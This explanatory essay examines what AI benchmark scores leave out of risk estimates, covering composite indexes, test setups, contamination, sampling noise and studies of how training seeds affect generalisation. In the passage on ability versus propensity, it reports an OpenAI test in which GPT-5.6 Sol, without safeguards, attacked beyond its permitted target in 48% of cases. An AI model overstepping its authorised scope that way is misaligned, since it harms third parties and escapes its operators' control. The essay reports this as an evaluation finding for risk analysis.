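# What benchmark scores leave out of AI risk estimates

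## What a benchmark score records and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models, and a model's score is the share of those tasks it completes under stated conditions. Developers publish dozens of scores with each new model, and the scores are easy to compare. People who estimate the risks of AI, such as the chance that a model helps someone carry out a serious cyberattack, therefore often start from a score and infer a level of harm from it. A score is limited evidence for such an estimate, because even a large benchmark covers a small part of what a model might do in use, and two models with the same score can differ on the rest.

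Two models from September 2026 have the same overall score on one index but rank differently on other tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines results on ten benchmarks into a single number, the Intelligence Index. On version 4.3, Claude Fable 5.1 from the AI developer Anthropic and GPT-6 Astra from its rival OpenAI shared first place with 53 each. Fable 5.1 did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 65.0% for Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for Astra when the models had access to tools. Astra did better in research mathematics, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each model had one attempt at each of 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Astra solved two while Fable 5.1 solved none.

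Humanity's Last Exam has a weight of 10% in version 4.3 of the index, so the 53 partly reflects how the models do on the exam. The index doesn't include the Erdős problems. Its exam results correspond only loosely to OpenAI's, because Artificial Analysis ran its own version on 2,158 text-only questions, while OpenAI's figures come from models with tools. Version 5.0 of the index, in October 2026, replaced the exam with a refined edition of 1,000 questions, and a November list of releases from Artificial Analysis (2026) already includes a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

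Astra solved two problems and Fable 5.1 solved none, which is a small margin. If two successes fell at random among the 136 attempts, both would go to the same model about half the time. Astra's results on repeated attempts are better evidence. It solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, including later attempts with larger budgets and varied setups. Epoch AI made no extra attempts with Fable 5.1, so the two models can be compared only on one attempt per problem at one budget.

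### The test setup

Every score comes from a particular test setup, which consists of the prompts, tools, software wrapper and computing budget used to test the model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes one in full. The model works in a sealed container with a command line, a text editor, mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It may spend up to $300 and 72 hours on each problem. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

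Each of these conditions affects the result. Astra solved three more problems in the extra attempts, and each solution cost more than $300. Requiring Lean can also lower a score, because a model that finds the decisive idea but cannot write it out in Lean within the budget gets no credit. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the written proof ran to 18 pages and the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. By 29 October 2026 people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI, so the low scores did not mean that the problems were too hard to solve.

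Differences in setup can also lead two organisations to publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests whether a model can finish technical jobs through a computer's command line. Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% for Astra and 52.0% for Fable 5.1, a lead of 7.1 points. OpenAI's table gives 57.9% and 55.8%, a lead of 2.1 points. Some of the difference between these leads may be chance, since the benchmark has only 66 tasks, each worth 1.5 points. Chance is less likely to explain the gap on a small cybersecurity benchmark, where an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5% under a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

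A benchmark score sometimes reflects more than one model. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's default fallback, which passes requests that trigger a safety filter to other Claude models. These models produced about 4% of the output. The score therefore measures Fable 5.1 together with its fallback, which is what customers get, and is a slightly imprecise measure of Fable 5.1 alone.

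### Capability profiles and composite indexes

A model's capability profile is how well it does on each kind of task, including kinds nobody has tested. No one could write out a full profile, because the list of possible tasks is endless. An unobserved ability is a part of the profile that none of the benchmarks in use measures. Whether an ability counts as unobserved depends on the evidence someone has. For example, both models' skill at proving open conjectures in Lean was unobserved for someone who knew only the Intelligence Index, although Epoch AI's results measured it roughly.

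A composite index is one number per model, computed from its scores on many benchmarks. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average. If a model scores s₁, s₂, … sₙ on the n components, and the weights w₁, w₂, … wₙ add up to 1, then

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

Other composites, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, fit a statistical model to the scores instead of averaging them. In a weighted average, two models tie when the weighted differences between their scores cancel out. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a weight of 10%, so Astra's 7.1-point lead there added 0.71 points to its lead on the index. If Fable 5.1's 7.8-point lead on Humanity's Last Exam had held in Artificial Analysis' own run, it would have been worth 0.78 points to Fable 5.1, nearly cancelling Astra's gain. The totals also reflect other tests. Astra led on AutomationBench-AA, which tests office workflows, while Fable 5.1 led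 on scientific programming and on AA-Briefcase, which tests long business projects and has the largest weight in the index, 15%. Because the published totals are whole numbers, two models shown as tied can differ by almost a full point.

The publisher chooses the components and their weights, and the ranking depends on those choices. On version 4.1.1 of the same index, Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 and Astra 61.2, according to OpenAI's table. Within days, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2, which added AA-Briefcase and a test of reading long documents and dropped a science quiz that had become too easy. Version 4.3 then added the harder Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench-AA. After these changes, the 4.5-point gap became a tie, although neither model had a new release.

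The two models' scores differ again when the tests are selected differently. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* compares them on indexes for particular fields. In healthcare, Fable 5.1 scores 58 and Astra 52 on a mix that includes a test of reasoning over long medical records, which the main index leaves out. In finance, they are a point apart. A hospital and a bank comparing the same two scores of 53 could therefore have quite different reasons to care which model they buy.

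### Three meanings of "the same score"

A toy example shows how much information the arithmetic discards. Suppose a composite index gives equal weight to two benchmarks, one in coding and one in science, with five tasks each. In the table, a 1 marks a task the model completes and a 0 marks a task it fails. The last column holds an eleventh task, outside both benchmarks, which no tester has run.

| Model | Coding, tasks 1–5 | Science, tasks 6–10 | Composite | Untested task |
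|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 1 0 (80%) | 1 1 0 0 0 (40%) | 60% | would fail |
| B | 1 1 0 0 0 (40%) | 1 1 1 1 0 (80%) | 60% | would fail |
| C | 0 1 1 1 1 (80%) | 0 0 0 1 1 (40%) | 60% | would fail |
| D | 1 1 1 1 0 (80%) | 1 1 0 0 0 (40%) | 60% | would succeed |

All four models have a composite score of 60%. A model can complete exactly six of ten tasks in 210 ways, all of which produce that score. Knowing model A's two benchmark scores, 80% and 40%, narrows the 210 patterns to 50, and knowing the result of every task narrows them to one. But those results don't settle whether the model would complete an eleventh task, and each further untested task doubles the number of patterns that fit the data. Some of these patterns are far more likely than others, because a model that completes hard tasks usually completes the easy ones too, but more than one remains possible.

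"The same score" can therefore mean three things. One is that two models have equal composite scores but different component scores, as Fable 5.1 and Astra did in September. This kind of difference is easy to find if the index's publisher prints the component scores.

Models A and C have equal scores on every benchmark but complete different tasks. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, may provide a real example. In OpenAI's table, Fable 5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both score 93.7%, so each missed about a dozen questions, but the percentages don't show whether they missed the same ones. Task-by-task results would show this, where testers release them. Epoch AI names the problems that Astra solved on the Erdős benchmark, so a reader can see which two make up the 3%. Even such a list depends partly on chance. On one of the problems outside the scored run, Astra succeeded in two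 of four attempts, so a single attempt could have succeeded or failed.

Models A and D give identical results on every task and differ only outside the tests. Fable 5.1 and its predecessor Fable 5 come close to this on mathematics. Both failed all 68 Erdős problems, and they tie at 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, an earlier Epoch AI benchmark of mathematics problems. But on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of research tasks carried out through a command line, OpenAI reports 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 21.4% for Fable 5. The Erdős result makes this a somewhat weak example, because almost any two models would look alike on a test that both fail completely. Still, a forecaster with only the mathematics results would have missed the gap on Terminal-Bench Science.

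This last kind of difference is the hardest to detect because it does not appear anywhere in the existing data, including the component scores and task-by-task results. Running the same tasks again, or adding decimals to the score, only gives a more precise picture of abilities on which the two models already agree. Someone has to guess what kind of task might separate the models and then run a new test. A suitable test happened to exist for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Without one, readers cannot tell from the benchmark table whether two models are alike in every respect or differ sharply outside the benchmarks.

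### From scores to risk

Harm depends on what a model can do with real targets and users, but forecasts often start from a benchmark score. Suppose that some harm requires the eleventh task in the toy table. Model D could contribute to it and model A could not, yet a forecaster who asks how dangerous "a model that scores 60%" would be has to give one answer for both. That answer will be an average over the models that fit the score. Cybersecurity offers a real example of the gap between tests and use. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and 39.0% on a version that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months. Some of those newer flaws may not permit a full attack, so the drop may overstate the weakness. The perfect score, meanwhile, sets only a lower bound on the model's ability. OpenAI supplemented the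 benchmarks with assessments by security experts, who found that Astra without its production safeguards could also attack well-protected software through previously unknown flaws.

A model's ability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when given the choice. A model with more ability to cause harm may have less propensity to do so. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond the target it had permission to attack in 48% of cases, while Astra, the more capable attacker, did so in none. A benchmark score can reflect both ability and propensity. Artificial Analysis sets a task's score on AutomationBench-AA to zero if the model breaks any of the task's guardrails, even if it achieved every objective, so a low score may reflect carelessness as much as lack of skill. Refusals can also lower scores. OpenAI left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three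 biology and chemistry benchmarks because they refuse most of the questions, and a score near zero would have reflected those refusals rather than the models' knowledge of biology. A full estimate of risk needs both ability and propensity. The question of what equal scores hide is mainly about ability, but propensity matters where refusals or broken rules lower a score that readers take for a measure of skill.

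## Why models with equal scores perform differently on other tasks

Fable 5.1 and Astra come from different companies, so many things could explain why they tie on one index and differ on other tests. Researchers can rule out most of these explanations by training the same model many times on the same data and changing only the random numbers used in training. If the copies score alike on one test but differently on another, differences in data or design cannot be the reason.

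### Training data leave some behaviour open

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, ran this experiment with BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a large collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples. On another 9,815 pairs from MNLI, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of these pairs.

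The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies, with a mean of 19%. On pairs with an extra phrase such as "behind the manager", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

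Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so even the best copies did only modestly better than chance, and those near zero were applying the shortcut almost every time. The copies' results were fairly consistent in five of HANS's six main categories, including some in which nearly all of them failed. Training had therefore led the copies to behave alike in many ways and differently in a few, and the MNLI scores did not show which behaviours would vary. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit the training data about equally well, so the starting weights and the order of examples determine which one a copy reaches.

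D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied the same problem in images, medicine and language. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on new data from the same source, much as the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions. A different, more familiar failure occurs when the training data reward the wrong thing. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every model trained on those images should learn to use the ink, whereas an underspecified process produces models whose faults differ from one to the next.

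Their main image experiment used 50 copies of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. They also fine-tuned a larger model, BiT, in 30 separate runs from one pretrained version (fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task). They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs and on damaged versions of them.

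| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy | Spread across copies (standard deviation) | BiT, mean accuracy | Spread across copies (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points | 72.3% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 55.5% | 0.8 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 46.2% | 1.9 points |

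The spread in accuracy among copies of ResNet-50 was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images also predicted its accuracy on damaged ones poorly, since none of the correlations was clearly different from zero. The larger model did better in every row but still varied much more on damaged images than on ordinary ones.

### Whether large language models behave the same way

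More recent experiments show the same effect in small language models. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models saw each city only as a code and had to work out the map from the statements. All 278 models finished with a loss, the measure of error that training reduces, within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities. Each fine-tuning example used four cities, either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, and the test mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the test ranged from 7% to 50%.

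Earlier results were little help in predicting which models would pass the mixed test. The median model scored 89% on new angle questions of the kind it had trained on, and models that failed the mixed test did as well on these questions as models that passed. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that scored 30% or more on the mixed test.

Yang and Park traced the difference to the internal map each model had formed. When they trained a weak model to imitate a strong model's internal map, its score on the mixed test rose from about 7% to 28%. When they instead trained it to imitate the strong model's outputs, the two models agreed more often on ordinary text, but the mixed-test score stayed at about 7%. So in this case a weak model could become more like a strong one on everything their developers were measuring without gaining the ability it lacked. However, the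 experiment used a tiny model and an artificial task. In real language models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, Yang and Park reproduced only the transfer of an ability from one copy to another.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) worked with somewhat larger models in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They erased the final layers of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and retrained 80 copies on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, the copies of the 500-million-parameter version split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the rate for guessing. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around 25% or higher on the same mix, so the random seed mattered less for the bigger model.

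*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that some abilities appear suddenly and partly at random during training in Pythia, a family of open research models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) found that 50 training runs of Pythia models in the same range of sizes were highly consistent overall, with a few outliers. These findings are compatible, because a model's general progress can be steady even if when it gains a particular skill depends partly on chance. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions of larger models grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Predictions of rare words converged less reliably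 than predictions of common ones.

Even large models from different developers can score similarly on some tests and far apart on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, on the kind of sentence-pair task that McCoy and colleagues used. After training on the SNLI dataset, the largest OPT model (30 billion parameters) scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI, while the largest OLMo2 model (32 billion) scored 98.0% and 84.1%. But on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, OLMo2 scored 69.6% and OPT scored 49.7%, which is no better than guessing. On SciTail, a set of science questions, OPT scored 76.8% and OLMo2 scored 60.7%.

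Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether a model that does better than expected on one unfamiliar test tends to do so on others. After removing the part of each result that the model's score on its training task could predict, they found that results on some pairs of tests rose and fell together, while results on others moved in opposite directions. The pattern varied from model to model and was no clearer in larger models.

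We don't know whether copies of a frontier model would vary as much as the copies of BERT, because training such a model dozens of times would cost too much. The evidence from Qwen2.5 and from next-word predictions suggests they would vary less. But risk forecasters usually compare models that differ in data and design as well as seed, and the OPT and OLMo2 results are more relevant to those comparisons.

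### Breadth and reliability

Two models can also have the same average score when one always answers a limited set of questions correctly and the other answers a wider set correctly only some of the time. This difference is not visible in scores from a benchmark that asks each question once, in one wording. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured it by asking each question in several wordings.

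The researchers had one language model rewrite the questions in different structures and tones, and threw out rewrites that shared more than 80% of their words with the original. Two other language models then checked that each remaining rewrite still asked the same thing, and a separate program checked that each rewrite and its original implied each other. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic checks on 97% to 98% of the 1,072 pairs they reviewed. The final sets had a median of seven to ten wordings per question, across six benchmarks.

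The share of wordings that a model answers correctly is the question's accessibility for that model, A. The list of these shares over all the questions is the model's accessibility profile. From the profile, Faghih and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one success in five wordings, which they call Access@5, and the chance of five successes, which they call Reliable@5:

Access@5 = average of 1 − (1 − A)⁵

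Reliable@5 = average of A⁵

Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in every wording and the other 40 in none, while a second model answers each question correctly in 60% of its wordings. Both average 60%. If each question is asked in five randomly chosen wordings, the first model answers 60% of the questions correctly at least once (Access@5) and 60% correctly all five times (Reliable@5). For the second model, the expected figures are 99% and 8%.

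Real models differ less than this, but some of the gaps are large. On MMLU, Meta's LLaMA-3 8B and its successor LLaMA-3.1 8B had averages within 0.1 points of each other, but LLaMA-3 scored 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5. On BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software tools correctly, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B also had nearly equal averages, but GPT-5.4-Mini scored 9.6 points higher on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points lower on Access@5.

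Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose averages were within two points. In 53% of the pairs, one model led on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. Many of these reversals were tiny, and both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 pairs. In eight of those 11, the evidence for both gaps was strong. Among these models, large trade-offs therefore seem to be uncommon when averages are close, although small ones are common.

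The measure that matters for risk depends on how serious a failure would be. Someone who can check each answer and try again benefits from breadth, while an automated system whose errors nobody catches needs reliability. A forecaster cannot tell from a 60% score alone which of these users a model would help more. A language model wrote the rewordings, so they may be more or less varied than real users' questions.

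### Parts of the job that a test omits

A test may measure one step of a job accurately and leave out the steps around it. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a clear case of this in telephone customer service. Most voice assistants convert the caller's speech to text, pass the text to a language model, and convert the model's reply back to speech. The model generates the reply and selects which of the company's software tools to use. Many existing benchmarks check whether it selects the right tool.

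MTVA-Bench simulates whole calls in text. Another language model plays the caller, and a simulated company database responds to whatever the tested model sends. The benchmark has 490 scenarios in seven languages. Half of the overall score measures how well the model does the task, including whether it uses the right tools with the right details and gets consent first. The other half measures how well it handles the conversation, including whether it remembers what the caller said.

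Six of the seven models that Mishra and colleagues tested scored similarly on choosing the right tool, earning 82.3% to 88.7% of the available points, but their overall scores ranged from 49.5 to 73.9. The six varied more on passing the right details to the tool (64.9% to 78.1%) and on achieving what the caller had asked for (42.4% to 73.3%). Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best model at choosing tools, finished third overall.

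Some of the failures would be obvious to any caller. GPT-5.2 made 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls without saying anything to the caller. Qwen3.8-27B wrote mostly in Latin letters in 43 of its 60 Hindi conversations, and a Hindi speech program cannot read those aloud properly. Neither failure lowered the models' task scores. The scores of GPT-5.2, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Luna were within half a point of one another on the task half but spanned 18 points on the conversation half.

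The exact spread is less certain than the general finding. A language model graded the conversations and part of the task, and nobody has checked its grades against human grades on the full set of calls. Each model had one attempt per scenario. GPT-5.6 Sol came first, and having written the scenarios may have helped it. The 24.4-point spread also depends on the researchers' choice to count the conversation as half the score. However, ordinary program code checked the details that models passed to the tools, and on that measure the spread was already twice as wide as on tool choice.

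A harmful project may require someone to combine technical skills, recover from errors and judge whether a step has worked. A benchmark that tests each skill separately could miss differences between models in these abilities.

### Targeted training and leaked test items

Developers choose which tasks to train on, and a popular benchmark is an obvious target. Training on similar questions can raise a score much faster than the ability readers associate with it. In the experiment with Qwen2.5, most of the small copies scored near 0% on MMLU when exam questions made up 5% of the retraining data, but all 80 scored around 25% or higher when the share was above 20%. Zhao and colleagues explain that much of the improvement came from learning to answer in the right format, because a model that cannot do this scores zero however much it knows. These were damaged models relearning a skill, so the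 effect is probably smaller in normal training.

Test questions can also enter the training data directly, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model can solve half of all new tasks, and a 40-task test includes eight tasks whose answers it has memorised. It will solve those eight and, on average, 16 of the other 32, for a score of 60%. A model that can solve 60% of new tasks would get the same score on average. On a fresh set of tasks, the first model would average 50% and the second 60%. Running the old test again would not reveal this difference, because the first model would still have the eight answers memorised.

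Comparing a model's scores on a public test and a newer version can reveal contamination. Astra scored much lower on OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench than on the public one, but contamination is only one possible reason. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or Astra may have trained heavily on similar exercises without seeing the test itself. To isolate contamination, a tester would need new tasks of the same difficulty, ideally confirmed by testing people or an older model on both sets.

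Searching the training data for test questions is often impractical. Most developers do not publish their data, and even public data can be too large to search easily, as Boglioni and colleagues found with OLMo2. The indirect checks they tried were mostly inconclusive. Forecasters will usually have to allow for the possibility that contamination has raised some models' scores by an unknown amount.

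### Effects of the test setup

A change of setup can change a score much more than it did on Terminal-Bench 4.0. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model works out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software wrapper and 99.9% with a wrapper that uses OpenAI's features for managing the information a model keeps available during a long task.

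The foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other models, since every model can run with the standard wrapper. The 99.9% better indicates what Astra can achieve with software built to suit it, which is often what a risk forecaster wants to know. Another model might match Astra's 62.7% with the standard wrapper but gain little from a better one, so two models with equal scores could differ greatly in what they can achieve.

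A change of setup can raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of the Qwen3 model with and without its "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Thinking raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 39.5% to 54.0%, but lowered it on MMLU from 70.1% to 67.1%. The fall on MMLU was small because gains on some questions partly offset losses on others. The models became more likely to answer correctly on 25% of the questions and less likely on 32%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, accuracy on the original wording rose by 6.2 points, while the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording fell by 4.4 points.

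When Faghih and colleagues used software to search for better prompts, average accuracy rose by 7.7 points on TruthfulQA but fell by 2.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model's capability profile therefore depends on the setup in which it is tested, and a forecaster who assumes that better prompting would raise every score by a similar amount will sometimes predict a gain when the score would fall.

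### How much of a gap is sampling noise

A sceptic could reply that many differences between models are just luck, and on small tests this is often right. If a model scores a share p on n independent tasks, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a 60% score on 40 tasks is √(0.6 × 0.4/40), or about 7.7 percentage points. The model's success rate on all tasks of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%. If two models each take a separate test of this size, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 11 points, so the scores of two equally able models would differ by more than 11 points roughly a third of the time. Reducing the standard error of a single score to one point would take 2,400 tasks.

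This error has two parts, and repeated runs reduce only one of them. The first comes from the model, which may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The second comes from the selection of tasks, since another 40 might have suited the model better or worse. A model that always solves the same 24 tasks and always fails the other 16 will score 60% on every run, but its score on new tasks is still uncertain by 7.7 points. If the model instead has a 60% chance of solving each task, all of the uncertainty comes from variation between attempts, and more runs will reduce it.

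Most models fall between these extremes. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of the benchmark and a 30% chance for each task in the other half. Its score from one run has a standard error of 7.7 points, and its average score over ten runs has a standard error of 5.1. More runs could reduce this only to about 4.7, and reducing it further would require new tasks.

A tester can check whether a difference between two models is real or noise by running both several times on the same tasks and comparing the gap between their averages with the variation among each model's own runs. Using the same tasks also prevents one model from getting an easier set by chance. On MTVA-Bench, the uncertainty ranges for the top two models' overall scores overlap, at 71.2 to 76.3 and 67.2 to 72.4. But when Mishra and colleagues compared the two scenario by scenario, the leader was 4.1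 points ahead, with an uncertainty range of 1.7 to 6.5. Each model was run only once, so that range doesn't include variation between runs.

Faghih and colleagues tested whether rewording a question changes the correctness of a model's answers more than repeating it does. They asked four models the same questions in seven wordings, using each wording five times. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Rewording produced more disagreement than repetition in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Yang and Park made a similar check by fine-tuning seven of their models 14 times each. Results varied much less between repeats of one model than between different models, except for models of middling ability.

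The strongest evidence that differences between training runs are mostly noise comes from *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023). Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with different random seeds, and some copies beat others by more than a percentage point on the standard test. But when Jordan split the test into halves, the top quarter of copies on the first half were only 0.02% better than average on the second, so almost all of the apparent differences in quality were noise. The copies really did differ when the test images came from a different source than the training images.

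D'Amour and colleagues found the same contrast with their image classifiers. They calculated how much the copies' scores would vary if errors were random. On the standard test, the variation was within the range expected from random errors. On ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects photographed in unusual settings, random errors would make the ResNet-50 copies vary as much as they did only about 0.2% of the time. The evidence was weaker in a medical example, where they compared ten copies of a skin-condition classifier across patients with different skin types. For one type, with 437 images, chance could easily explain the extra variation between copies. For another, with 798 images, chance would produce as much variation as they saw about 3% of the time, which is weak evidence because they had checked several skin types.

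## How much a score reveals about abilities it does not test

A model that does well in mathematics usually does well in coding and science too, so its score in one field is evidence about the others. Researchers can estimate how strong this evidence is by comparing the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Models with equal scores on one benchmark can still differ in other abilities, but they differ less than they would if every benchmark measured a separate skill.

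### Scores on different benchmarks rise together

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks in its database. A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the same models, from 1 for identical orders through 0 for unrelated orders to −1 for reversed ones. Across 17 benchmarks, the median was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different ones, so a model's rank in mathematics is almost as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics benchmark. These figures are approximate, since some pairs had as few as five models in common, and Epoch AI's newsletter gives the same two category medians but counts 15 benchmarks.

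Other collections of scores show the same pattern. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses the July 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard, for which one company runs every model in the same way. Ninety-six entries had results on all twelve benchmarks that Zhu chose, although some entries were the same model at different reasoning settings. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Four of the twelve imitate paid professional work, and these correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another.

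When scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, statisticians describe the pattern with a single dimension called a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the typical share in tests of people at 40% to 60%. On this evidence, a single test score reveals more about a language model's other abilities than about a person's.

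Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any benchmark will place a model from 2025 above one from 2019, so scores collected over many years will show high correlations even if the benchmarks disagree about models of the same age. Epoch AI warns about this effect. Its data include time horizons from the testing organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The time horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while the data on Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, include only models from December 2024 onwards, which leaves much more room for disagreement with other benchmarks.

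Release date alone could produce a strong correlation between two benchmarks. Suppose it explains 75% of the variance in each and nothing else connects them. The benchmarks would then correlate at 0.75 across all models, but not at all among models released in the same month.

Real benchmark scores stay correlated after researchers adjust for time. Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The trend explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. The remaining scores still correlated at 0.71 on average, and the general factor's share of the variance fell only from 90% to 77%. Zhu used far more data and found that the same kind of adjustment lowered the first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to 59.6%.

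Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard and concluded that its dominant factor was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Zhu reports that the average correlation between scores fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. The lower figures are the better guide for forecasters, who usually want to compare models of about the same age and scale.

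### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension accounts for most of the variation, a single number per model should predict most scores fairly well. The Epoch Capabilities Index is built on this idea. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind it, which is meant to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Many models have no benchmark in common because developers stop using old ones once most models score near 100%.

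The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model's expected score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. The expected score is 50% when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, close to 100% when capability is much higher, and close to 0% when it is much lower. The slope determines how quickly the score rises in between. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. A model needs about 35 more points on the capability index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

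Benchmarks can be put on one scale if some models have taken more than one of them. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1. Model P has taken only the easy benchmark and scored 88%, which the formula converts to a capability of 2. Model Q scored 95% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is about 3. Q also scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must also be about 3. Model R has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 73%, which puts its capability one unit above that difficulty, at 4. R is therefore two units ahead of P, although they have no benchmark in common. The formula also predicts that P would score 27% on the hard benchmark.

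Nobody knows the slopes in advance and the scores are noisy, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of what a complete table would contain. The published index has since grown, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives index values for 264 models, each with at least four scores. If a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, the index uses the highest. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

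The single number works well on the benchmarks that go into it. Ho and colleagues found that it explained 71% of the variance in scores on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the same scores helped determine the capabilities.

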